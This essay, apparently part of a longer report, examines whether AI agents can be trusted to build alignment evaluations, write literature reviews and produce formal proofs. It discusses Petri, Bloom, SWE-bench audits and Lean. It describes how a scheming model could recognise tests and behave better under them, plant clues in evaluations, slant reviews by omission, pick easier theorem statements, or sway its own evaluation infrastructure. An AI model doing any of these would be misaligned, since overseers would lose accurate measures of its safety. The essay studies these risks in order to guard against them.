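Petri, the testing tool that Anthropic's agents faced in the trials on alignment failures, automates much of the work between choosing a target and interpreting the result. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" describing a situation in ordinary language. In one of Anthropic's examples, an AI system that advises doctors reads a memo revealing that administrators shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The system also has access to a file that can turn off monitoring of its recommendations.

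A model called the auditor plays the user, invents the files and tools, and responds to whatever the tested model does. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as whether the tested model deceived its user. The judge must first pick out relevant passages, which makes it less likely to invent details.

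Petri saves a lot of time. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test of how much models depend on their written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. But people still supplied the ideas. In October 2025, Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying a scenario someone had given them. Models have improved since then, so this limit may not last.

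An auditor can also change what a test measures. In one set of scenarios, Anthropic wanted to know whether a model would decide for itself to report wrongdoing by its employer. The auditor sometimes asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know, and the test then measured how well the model followed instructions. This was obvious in the transcript but impossible to see from the score.

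Petri searches for behaviour that researchers may not expect. Bloom, a tool that Gupta and colleagues built, measures how often a behaviour that researchers have chosen occurs. It writes scenarios from a description of the behaviour, runs them and reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Gupta and colleagues used it to build tests of four behaviours and run them on 16 models in only a few days.

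### How reliable are the graders?

One way to test a grader is to have it score the same transcripts twice. In Anthropic's preliminary experiments with Petri, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85, where 1 would mean the transcripts were ranked in the same order both times. This test measures only consistency, so a grader that makes the same mistakes both times can still do well on it.

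Gupta and colleagues therefore compared Bloom's graders with people by labelling 40 transcripts by hand and having 11 models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human labels, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Agreement was highest where the behaviour was clearly present or clearly absent.

These results are good, but the sample is small. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. Each of the 12 behaviours had only three or four transcripts, too few to show that the grader could recognise any particular behaviour. Gupta and colleagues had also refined the grading instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which probably helped the two Claude models rank highest.

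A grader may also favour models from its own company. When Anthropic had five models judge the same Petri transcripts, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower misalignment scores than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every transcript. This reduces the effect of any one model's bias, but it doesn't correct mistakes the models share.

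Gupta and colleagues also checked all of Bloom, from the scenarios to the scores. They used system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to give models ten different quirks, then tested whether Bloom could distinguish these models from ordinary ones. It could for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

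The result depended on which model ran the conversations. For a quirk called "increasing pep", most of the models that Gupta and colleagues tried in this role produced a gap of about six points between the altered model and the ordinary one, but GPT-5 produced only a one-point gap. A laboratory that used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely present, even with a perfect grader.

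### Tests that the tested model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better when it notices a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations like those in an evaluation, but it notices 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those. The measured rate of misbehavior will be 2%. If the model notices only 40% of the tests in a more realistic version of the evaluation, the measured rate will rise to 6%, even though the model has not changed.

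A careless builder can let a model identify a test from details that have nothing to do with the behaviour being measured, such as the file name "scheming_test.py". Anthropic found other examples in Petri's transcripts, including messages dated 2024, which a model trained on later material could recognise as out of date. Petri's auditor also used "curious" 233 times as often as people do in ordinary conversations with chatbots, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

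Bowkis and colleagues point out that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model may identify an AI-written test as a test through details that no human reviewer would think to check. A reviewer who read only a few messages, for example, might find nothing odd about the word "curious". Reviewers can find some of these clues with statistics on word use, but only the ones they decide to count.

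For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that flags anything implausible for the auditor to rewrite before the tested model sees it. Researchers also rewrote the seed instructions by hand to add more concrete detail. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new instructions alone.

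These figures count only cases where a model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic expected unstated awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. Some clues also can't be removed from a test. For example, a test of whether a model abuses its authority must give it some authority to abuse, which may itself look suspicious.

Coding agents are especially important to test well because they have the access a model would need to plant a hidden flaw in software or copy itself elsewhere. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an extension of Petri that runs the tested model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, so the auditor no longer has to invent the tools and system prompt. In a second method, the tested model criticises the auditor's messages and picks the most realistic version.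 Even with both methods, models shown a test beside a genuine conversation picked the genuine one more than half the time. The second method also assumes that the tested model answers honestly, and a scheming model could approve the version it found easiest to recognise as a test.

### How often people build flawed tests

People build flawed tests too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem describes a fault in a real piece of software, and a model solves it by changing the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI had hired software engineers to remove unfair problems from an earlier version, and three engineers independently reviewed each candidate problem.

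OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem, for example, required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the instructions did not ask for.

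OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Human engineers also reviewed the same set, with five engineers per task, and judged 249 to be broken.

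The agents did reasonably well overall, but they were worst at spotting tests that let incomplete work pass. This was the most common issue the engineers found, in 9.4% of all tasks (about 69), while the agents' review found it in 4.1% (about 30). An alignment test with the same fault would let bad behaviour pass.

Software is also one of the easier things to test, because a program either passes or fails. If three expert reviews per problem left this many flaws in a coding benchmark, tests of honesty or loyalty probably contain at least as many. A laboratory that delegates evaluation building should not expect perfect tests, but the tests it had before were not perfect either.

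### Why missed failures are worse than false alarms

An evaluation can report bad behaviour that did not occur, or miss bad behaviour that did. People usually find the first kind of error. If a new model appears to lie in 30% of conversations, someone will read the transcripts, because the result could delay the model's release.

Anthropic's work on whistleblowing shows how an alarming result can lead researchers to a weakness in the test. After models tested with Petri reported their simulated employers to outsiders, researchers rewrote some of the scenarios so that the employer did nothing wrong. In one, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean. Models still sometimes reported the company, though less often, which suggests that they were partly playing a role in what looked like a story about a scandal.

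When an evaluation misses bad behaviour, the result looks good, so people have less reason to investigate than they would after a bad result. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that o3 often failed, so it was suited to finding tests that rejected correct solutions, but it was not designed to find wrong solutions among the problems that o3 seemed to have solved.

Fixing only the tests that raise false alarms can make a set of tests more misleading. Suppose an agent builds 100 tests, ten of which raise false alarms and ten of which miss real failures. Researchers who investigate every alarm will fix the first ten but not the second ten, so every remaining error will make the model look safer than it is. A scheming agent would also prefer errors of this kind.

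Researchers can catch a falsely reassuring result if they compare results closely enough. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic, unrequested actions. Researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably not noticed the temptation, because the more realistic scenarios introduced it later and among mundane details. The drop could otherwise have passed for better behaviour.

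### How a flaw spreads

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors become more serious once agents both design metrics and optimise against them. They expect agent-designed metrics to contain more hard-to-spot flaws than human-designed ones, and every later study that optimises against such a metric inherits its flaws.

In the test of whether coding agents hide their mistakes, for example, the grader might count false statements but ignore omissions. If other agents then try 150 training methods, the highest score may go to one that teaches models to say nothing about their mistakes. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the same grader will get the same good score, even with new scenarios. If the laboratory then uses the method on a model it plans to release, the grader's flaw will lead to a product that doesn't report its mistakes.

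Using existing evaluations to train agents to build better ones does not solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues consider training an agent to predict the results of honesty evaluations, in the hope that it will learn to design new ones. If the existing evaluations measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict a bad measure.

### Which safeguards help

People should choose what to measure and write it down before the agent starts, with examples of borderline cases and how to classify them. Otherwise the agent makes those decisions as it writes the scenarios and the grader, and people may never notice. The agent can still suggest behaviours to test, as long as it is not the only source of suggestions.

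The best way to check the finished test is to run it on models with known faults, because a failure it misses would otherwise look like evidence of safety. The test should flag the faulty models and clear sound ones. Bloom succeeded with nine quirks out of ten, which is encouraging, but a model instructed to behave oddly is probably easier to catch than one that has learned to hide a fault. As with interpretability tools, another team should prepare the faulty models in ways the builder does not know. Some faults should be subtle, so that a test that catches only blatant ones fails.

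Someone other than the builder should supply the grader, and people should compare its verdicts with their own judgements of the specific behaviour being evaluated. They also need to read a random sample of the conversations the grader passed, because any bad behaviour it missed will be among those.

Independent control of the tools also helps. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders can regard its results as neutral. Meridian can stop an AI company from adjusting the tool in its own favour. However, Petri still needs models to act as auditor and judge, and most capable models come from the companies whose models it tests.

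### When a model should not build the test

As with interpretability tools, a model should not build the tests that people will use to decide whether to trust it, its copies or its successors. A scheming model could include a clue that only those models would recognise, and even an honest model may fail to test for problems that it overlooks in its own behaviour.

The test might also have appeared in the successor's training data. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce details or solutions of some SWE-bench Verified problems from memory. If a laboratory trains its next model on records of the current model's work, those records could include the tests the next model will face.

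Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, discloses that staff used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could use this role to influence how its capabilities are measured. It judged the risk small because its training methods seemed unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the model may have helped to repair some of the infrastructure used to test for such goals.

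A laboratory can give the work to an older model that it has more reason to trust, or to another developer's model. But an auditor can only simulate what it understands, so a weaker one may produce a software environment that the new model immediately recognises as fake. If only the new model can build a convincing environment, the laboratory can let it write that part and have others inspect and run the code. The new model should not choose the scenarios or do the grading.

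## Can literature synthesis be delegated?

Researchers usually read a literature review before they choose which experiments to run or which evaluations to build. Anyone who relies on a review accepts four claims:

1. Every source exists.
2. Every source supports the statement that cites it.
3. The review leaves out nothing important.
4. The overall picture is fair.

People can check line by line whether a review's sources exist and support its statements. To notice an omission or a slanted picture, they have to know about papers that the review does not mention.

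### Do the sources exist?

Language models that write references from memory often invent them. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) found that GPT-4o fabricated citations in 78–90% of cases when it had no search tool. The paper's own system, also called OpenScholar, finds relevant passages in a collection of 45 million papers, writes an answer from them, and then checks its citations. Its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

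Giving a model a search tool reduces the number of references it invents but does not eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web links that ten systems gave when answering research questions. It counted a link as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links, though some of those pages may have existed without the archive saving them.

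Deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that made a single search. But Google's agent accounted for most of that difference, inventing 13.3% of its links compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's.

Broken links are easy to correct. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a short program for testing links, the share of broken links in the models' answers fell below 1%.

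People who use AI tools do not always make such checks. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched large databases for 111 million references from scientific papers. Because some real references also fail to match a database, they measured how much the unmatched share had risen since language models came into wide use. By August 2025, it had risen by 0.27 percentage points in a sample of journal articles and by 1.91 points in SSRN, an archive of social science and law papers. Peer review removed few of the invented references. In a set of biology preprints, about 85% of them remained in the published journal versions.

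### Do the sources support the statements?

Human authors often misreport their sources too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical writing with the sources cited for them. About 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some way, and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. The rate has not improved since the 1980s.

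AI tools may do about as badly as people. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, found that 10–20% of claims were not supported by the sources cited. One report said a British investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. The studies covered different fields and defined errors differently, so they do not show whether people or AI tools are more accurate.

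Tools can do better on narrower tasks. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* compared a human reviewer with Elicit, an AI tool that searches for papers and extracts data from them. Only 4.3% of the data Elicit extracted from clinical trials deviated from the human's version, but nearly half was a partial match.

A summary can also misrepresent a paper by making its conclusion too broad. If a paper reports that a training method reduced lying in three small models, a summary might state only that the method reduces lying. A hurried checker would probably accept this claim, because the paper exists and is about the right method.

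Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for overgeneralization in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They classed a conclusion as broad if it described whole categories of people or things without saying how many, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% had a broad conclusion, as did 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Asking ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies raised its figure to 80%. The same request raised DeepSeek's figure from 46% to 87% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31% to 24%.

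Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of full medical articles with expert summaries. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the model summaries, while the expert summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect. Newer models may do better, and some of the changes were harmless, since a broad conclusion can be true. But a person who checks a review should check that each claim matches the paper in scope as well as topic.

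*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recommends that research agents link every key claim to the specific evidence for it, which would make this comparison faster. It also recommends that they show where sources contradict each other.

### How much do AI tools leave out?

Researchers measure omissions with recall, the share of the papers on an expert's list that a tool finds. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven deep-research agents could find papers on the topics of 72 widely cited surveys of language model research. The best agent, OpenAI's, had a recall of 20.9%. In a later test of newer systems, Qwen3.8-Max reached 25.1%, but it listed an average of 171 papers per topic, and only 8% of them were on the expert's list.

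These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because two experts would not choose exactly the same papers. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much two experts' lists would overlap.

A tool can cite its sources fairly accurately and still miss most of the literature. In *ReportBench* (2025), 79% of the cited statements in reports by OpenAI's Deep Research matched their sources, but the reports cited only 3.3% of the references in expert surveys. They had about ten references each, so they could not have covered much.

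Readers may not notice what is missing. *DeepSurvey* (2026) describes a specialised system with a much better recall of 63%. In blind comparisons, experts preferred the system's survey to a human one 83% of the time, even though it still missed papers. Experts also preferred answers from two versions of OpenScholar to human ones 51% and 70% of the time. However, Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that those answers averaged 706 and 1,447 words, compared with 424 for the human ones. The OpenScholar team cautions that such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis, according to Nature Asia (2026).

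People also miss papers. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* repeated four published reviews with Elicit. In all four, Elicit found eligible studies that the original authors had missed. The paper still concluded that Elicit was not ready to replace traditional searching.

Even an honest tool may be more likely to miss new papers. One of OpenScholar's three search methods takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword, and the system also uses citation counts to rank passages. A new paper reporting that a popular technique failed has had little time to collect citations. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025), a small test of Google's and OpenAI's tools, found that they relied mostly on existing surveys and summaries, which cannot include results published after them.

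### A misleading review without a false statement

Suppose a laboratory asks an untrusted agent to review research on a technique for detecting deception from a model's activations. Of the 45 relevant papers, 40 report that the technique worked on small models, and five report that it failed on large ones. The agent describes the 40 successes accurately and leaves out the five failures.

The full literature shows that the technique has worked on small models but failed on every large one. A reader of an incomplete synthesis would conclude that it works, and that mistake would matter a great deal to a laboratory planning to use it on a large model.

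All 40 papers in this review exist and support the statements about them, so checking every entry would reveal no more than checking five. A scheming agent could therefore mislead people by leaving out relevant papers, without writing anything false. An honest agent with a poor search tool might produce the same review.

A second search by an unrelated system could reveal the omission. If that system had a 25% chance of finding each missing paper, similar to the best recall in *TaxoBench*, it would have about a 76% chance of finding at least one of the five. Someone would then have to identify that paper among many irrelevant results.

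The calculation assumes that the system's chance of finding one paper does not depend on whether it finds the others. If all five papers used an unusual name for the technique, both systems might miss them all. Different models may also search in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues found that eight models agreed with one another more than two people did when sorting papers into categories. This is only indirect evidence about searching, but it is a reason to have a person do some of the searching too.

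Before they see the review, people can also list papers they already know and keep this list from the agent. If they knew ten of the 45 papers, chosen at random, the list would have a 73% chance of including at least one of the failures. But people are more likely to know famous successes, so they should try to include failures.

People could set an inclusion rule before the search, such as including every paper that tests the technique on a language model and reports its accuracy. They then run the search themselves and require the agent to give a reason for each paper it excludes. If the search finds the five failures, the agent has to include them or explain why they don't meet the rule. People should write the rule, because an agent could choose one that covered only small models.

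In one of the Elicit searches for *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, the tool ranked 5,000 records, passed 20 to the next stage and proposed three for use. A human reviewer examined all 20 and so could catch mistakes in the choice of three, but could not find relevant papers among the other 4,980. The researchers also planned conventional searches to extend coverage.

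None of these checks can find failures that nobody published. People may have to ask other researchers what they tried without success.

### Is the overall picture fair?

A review that included all 45 papers could still mislead readers by giving the successes ten pages and the failures one sentence. People who know the literature can notice this, but they may disagree about how much space the failures deserve.

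*TaxoBench* offers some evidence on a related skill, organising papers that someone else has found. Zhang and colleagues gave models the exact papers from each expert survey and asked them to arrange these into topics and subtopics. The models scored 28–30% on how closely each paper's place matched the expert's arrangement, compared with 27.5% for a list with no organisation. Two graduate students averaged 54% on ten of the surveys. Part of the gap arose because the models used fewer levels of subtopics, but the students still did better after the researchers corrected for this. Even a fair review may hide a pattern, such as a technique failing only on large models, if it is poorly organised.

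### Scoring a condensed body of research

Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to make a large body of research small enough for people to check. An agent would periodically produce a "compactification", a few new pieces of research that capture the findings of the whole body. A second agent would see only these pieces and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The compactification would score higher the more accurate these predictions were, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

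The score would let people measure how much information the condensed account preserves without reading every paper. But it could hide the omission in the deception example. If the account reported only that the technique works, the second agent might predict success for all 45 papers and be right about 40 of them, a score of 89%. People could correct for this by calculating accuracy separately for successes and failures and then averaging the two, which would lower the score to 50%.

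That correction works only if the original collection includes the failures. If an untrusted agent assembled the collection and left out the failures, the same account would score 100%. The score also does not measure whether the original papers are right. If all 40 successful tests shared a faulty dataset, an account that repeated their conclusions would still score well.

The second agent might also make correct predictions because it memorized the papers in training, as Claude recalled published circuits in Haklay and colleagues' experiment. People can estimate this effect by having the agent make the same predictions without the account. A harder problem is that the account might help another model while misleading human readers, like the altered autoencoder's implausible statements, so people would still need to compare it with some of the original papers.

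### What will people use the review for?

If a researcher uses a review only to find papers, an untrusted agent can write it. The researcher will read the papers before relying on them, so an invented reference wastes only a few minutes. If the review misses a paper, the researcher is no worse off than without the review, as long as they keep searching in other ways.

A review that sets a research agenda needs more checking. Bowkis and colleagues consider steering a body of research hard to supervise, because someone has to judge which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work is broad enough. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, relied on surveys by "librarian agents". Later experiments could expose a survey that exaggerated how well a method worked, but if the survey left out a good method, the agents might never try it, and no score would reveal the omission. A laboratory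 can reduce this risk by getting a second survey from an unrelated system and asking specialists which approaches both missed.

When a literature synthesis informs a safety decision, people should set the inclusion rule, run their own searches, and look specifically for failures. They should also read every paper the decision depends on and judge how far those papers share assumptions. An untrusted agent can suggest papers to add, but people should not stop looking just because it finds no contrary evidence.

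## Can formal proofs be delegated?

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, which leaves nothing to the reader's judgement. People can therefore check a proof much more reliably than a literature review or an experiment. Software called a proof assistant helps authors write proofs in this form. Lean, a proof assistant that several AI companies use, accepts a proof only if it passes a check by a small core program called the kernel. The rest of Lean helps people and AI systems write proofs.

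### A very small proof

This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line is the statement that for every natural number n there is a number k such that n + n = 2k, which means that doubling a number gives an even number. The second line is the proof. It sets k to n, then uses a fact from Lean's library, 2 × n = n + n, with the two sides swapped. The kernel checks that this fact has exactly the form the statement needs. If the proof had set k to n + 1, the kernel would have rejected it, because n + n does not equal 2(n + 1).

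If a scheming model writes a proof and the kernel correctly accepts it, the theorem follows from the axioms just as surely as if a trusted mathematician had written it. If the theorem is about all natural numbers, the proof covers every one of them, whereas a held-out test can only sample cases. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open mathematical problems, therefore treats an accepted proof as definitive rather than as evidence.

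### What people still have to trust

People have to trust the kernel, which can contain bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel, according to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report. Lean (2026) acknowledges in its release notes that a malicious program could have used the bug to get any statement accepted, even a false one.

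Checking a proof with a second kernel written by different programmers reduces this risk, and Lean (2026) lists several such kernels. But one of them, nanoda, had a separate bug at about the same time, and a single file could have exploited both that bug and the one in Lean's kernel. AI systems can also find such bugs. Patrick Hulin discovered another bug in Lean's kernel with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was fixed six days before the first one (Lean, 2026).

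Every proof also starts from axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. An author can add axioms, and a proof is worthless if one of them is the conclusion. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Both are easy to catch because Lean can list everything a proof assumes.

Definitions are harder to check than proofs. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) gives an example in which one line of code changes "+" to mean multiplication, so Lean accepts a proof that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid because 1 × 0 = 0, but the official tools still display the statement as 1 + 0 = 0. In alignment research, a definition can mislead in the same way without looking strange. For example, if "deceive" means making a false statement after writing down an intention to mislead, then a model that never writes down its intentions never deceives anyone by that definition.

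Finally, the formal statement has to express what people meant to ask, and the result has to apply to the AI system they care about, but the kernel cannot check either requirement.

### A correct proof of an easier problem

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof of problem 124, which had been open for about 30 years.

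The problem starts with a few whole numbers called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, and lists the powers of each one:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. The bases d must satisfy Σ 1/(d − 1) ≥ 1. For 3, 4 and 7, this sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

The proof is short. Take any entry N. The powers of a base d that are smaller than N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1), so the smaller powers of all the bases together add up to at least

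(N − 1) × Σ 1/(d − 1) ≥ N − 1

Each entry is therefore at most one more than the total of the smaller entries. Brown's criterion, a known result, then implies that every positive whole number is a sum of different entries.

But in a 1996 paper, Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder question, in which the lists leave out 1 and possibly other small powers. Without the 1s, the guaranteed total falls by one for each base and this argument fails.

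In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct but pointed out that it solved only the easier version of the problem. Erdős had posed that version in two obscure problem collections in 1997. Bloom speculated that he had meant the harder one and written it down wrongly. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, also thought that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis.

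Lean could not have detected this, because the proof did establish the formal statement. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle, believed this statement matched the problem on the website, and Bloom agreed that Erdős had asked it somewhere. The mismatch was between the written problem and what Erdős probably meant. It did little harm, because mathematicians who knew the 1996 paper noticed it within hours. If a laboratory asked a suspected model to prove that an oversight method was secure, the model could deliberately choose an easier version of the theorem, and there might be no earlier paper to compare it with.

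### How often formal statements are wrong

Mistakes of this kind are common even in mathematics, where people usually agree on what the terms mean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean. Contributors have fixed 291 that did not express the intended mathematics. In at least 83% of these, the original text was accurate and the mistake arose in translating it into Lean. The project requires a human expert to review every contribution.

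The project also looks for these mistakes by regularly running AI provers that try to prove and disprove the statements. When a prover succeeds, it is usually because the statement is wrong. Contributors also write small tests of their definitions. For example, a test that 1 + 0 = 1 would have failed immediately with Rute's altered "+".

An untrusted model has fewer ways to cheat when someone else writes the theorem statement before the model starts on the proof. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that, for Erdős problem 367, Alexeev let Aristotle complete the proof but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against exploits. *LeanMarathon* (2026) gave its agents two research papers and a separate file of target statements. The agents proved all seven target theorems in about 27,000 lines of Lean. A reviewer who trusts the Lean kernel can skip most of those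 lines and concentrate on the seven statements and the definitions they use.

### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. The formal statement came almost unchanged from the Formal Conjectures collection, so people had good reason to think the Lean proof established the right theorem.

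However, the Lean proof did not match the 166-page paper published with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found steps where the two used different arguments and reached different estimates. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves less. They claim only that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

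Bastounis and colleagues show how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the proof passed. Anyone who took the Lean result as a check on the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was valid.

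This difference doesn't matter to people who only need to know whether a theorem is true, but alignment researchers usually also need to know why it is true, so that they can judge whether a result will still hold when they change the method or the model. The Navier–Stokes proof has so far given little insight of that kind. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

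Translating a formal proof into ordinary mathematics, rather than the reverse, can help. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728, which Sothanaphan (2026) then translated in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. Someone still has to check that such translations are accurate.

An announcement can also overstate what the checked theorem establishes. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the Lean code proves existence only in a weak sense that the official problem description explicitly excludes. If this one critic is right, OpenAI's announcement was misleading even though the proof was valid.

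### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Without a formal version, people have to judge a proof by reading it. Bowkis and colleagues cite work by Feldman and Karbasi (2025) as an example of models writing compelling but false proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research problems and warns that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

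On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. By contrast, all ten results that OpenAI released in August had complete Lean proofs (Quartz, 2026).

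Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, some to repair proofs and others to clarify assumptions or correct a citation. These 17 manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the release. The true error rate could be much higher, because nobody has reported checking all the remaining manuscripts.

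Independent checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found that only seven were relevant and only one had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, by late November, some other manuscripts had needed corrections for errors that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones.

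Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague would have rejected it as a journal editor, even though it might be correct. A Lean proof would settle whether the theorem holds without his having to understand the paper.

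### How much alignment research can take this form?

Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check with experiments, formal methods or both. But researchers can use Lean only after they have defined every term precisely, which can be a large task even in mathematics. In the discussion of problem 124, Buzzard pointed out that nobody could yet state another famous conjecture with Lean's library, because the library defined neither of the quantities the conjecture relates. Mathematicians at least knew what those definitions should be, whereas alignment researchers have no agreed definition of deception.

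Researchers can more easily formalise theorems about simplified versions of oversight. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, the honest side in one form of debate can win without far more computing power than its opponent. Buhl and colleagues hope this form of debate will prevent obfuscated arguments. An untrusted model could extend such a proof or write it in Lean, but researchers would still have to test the assumptions by experiment.

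Researchers can also prove some properties of a neural network itself. Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and computes

2 × max(0, x − y) + max(0, y)

The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the first term is at most 2. The second term is at most 1, so the output never exceeds 3 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. The true maximum is 2, because the two terms cannot both reach their highest values at once. In a large network, the gap between the proven limit and the true maximum can grow from layer to layer until the limit is useless. Better methods give tighter limits but take more computing power.

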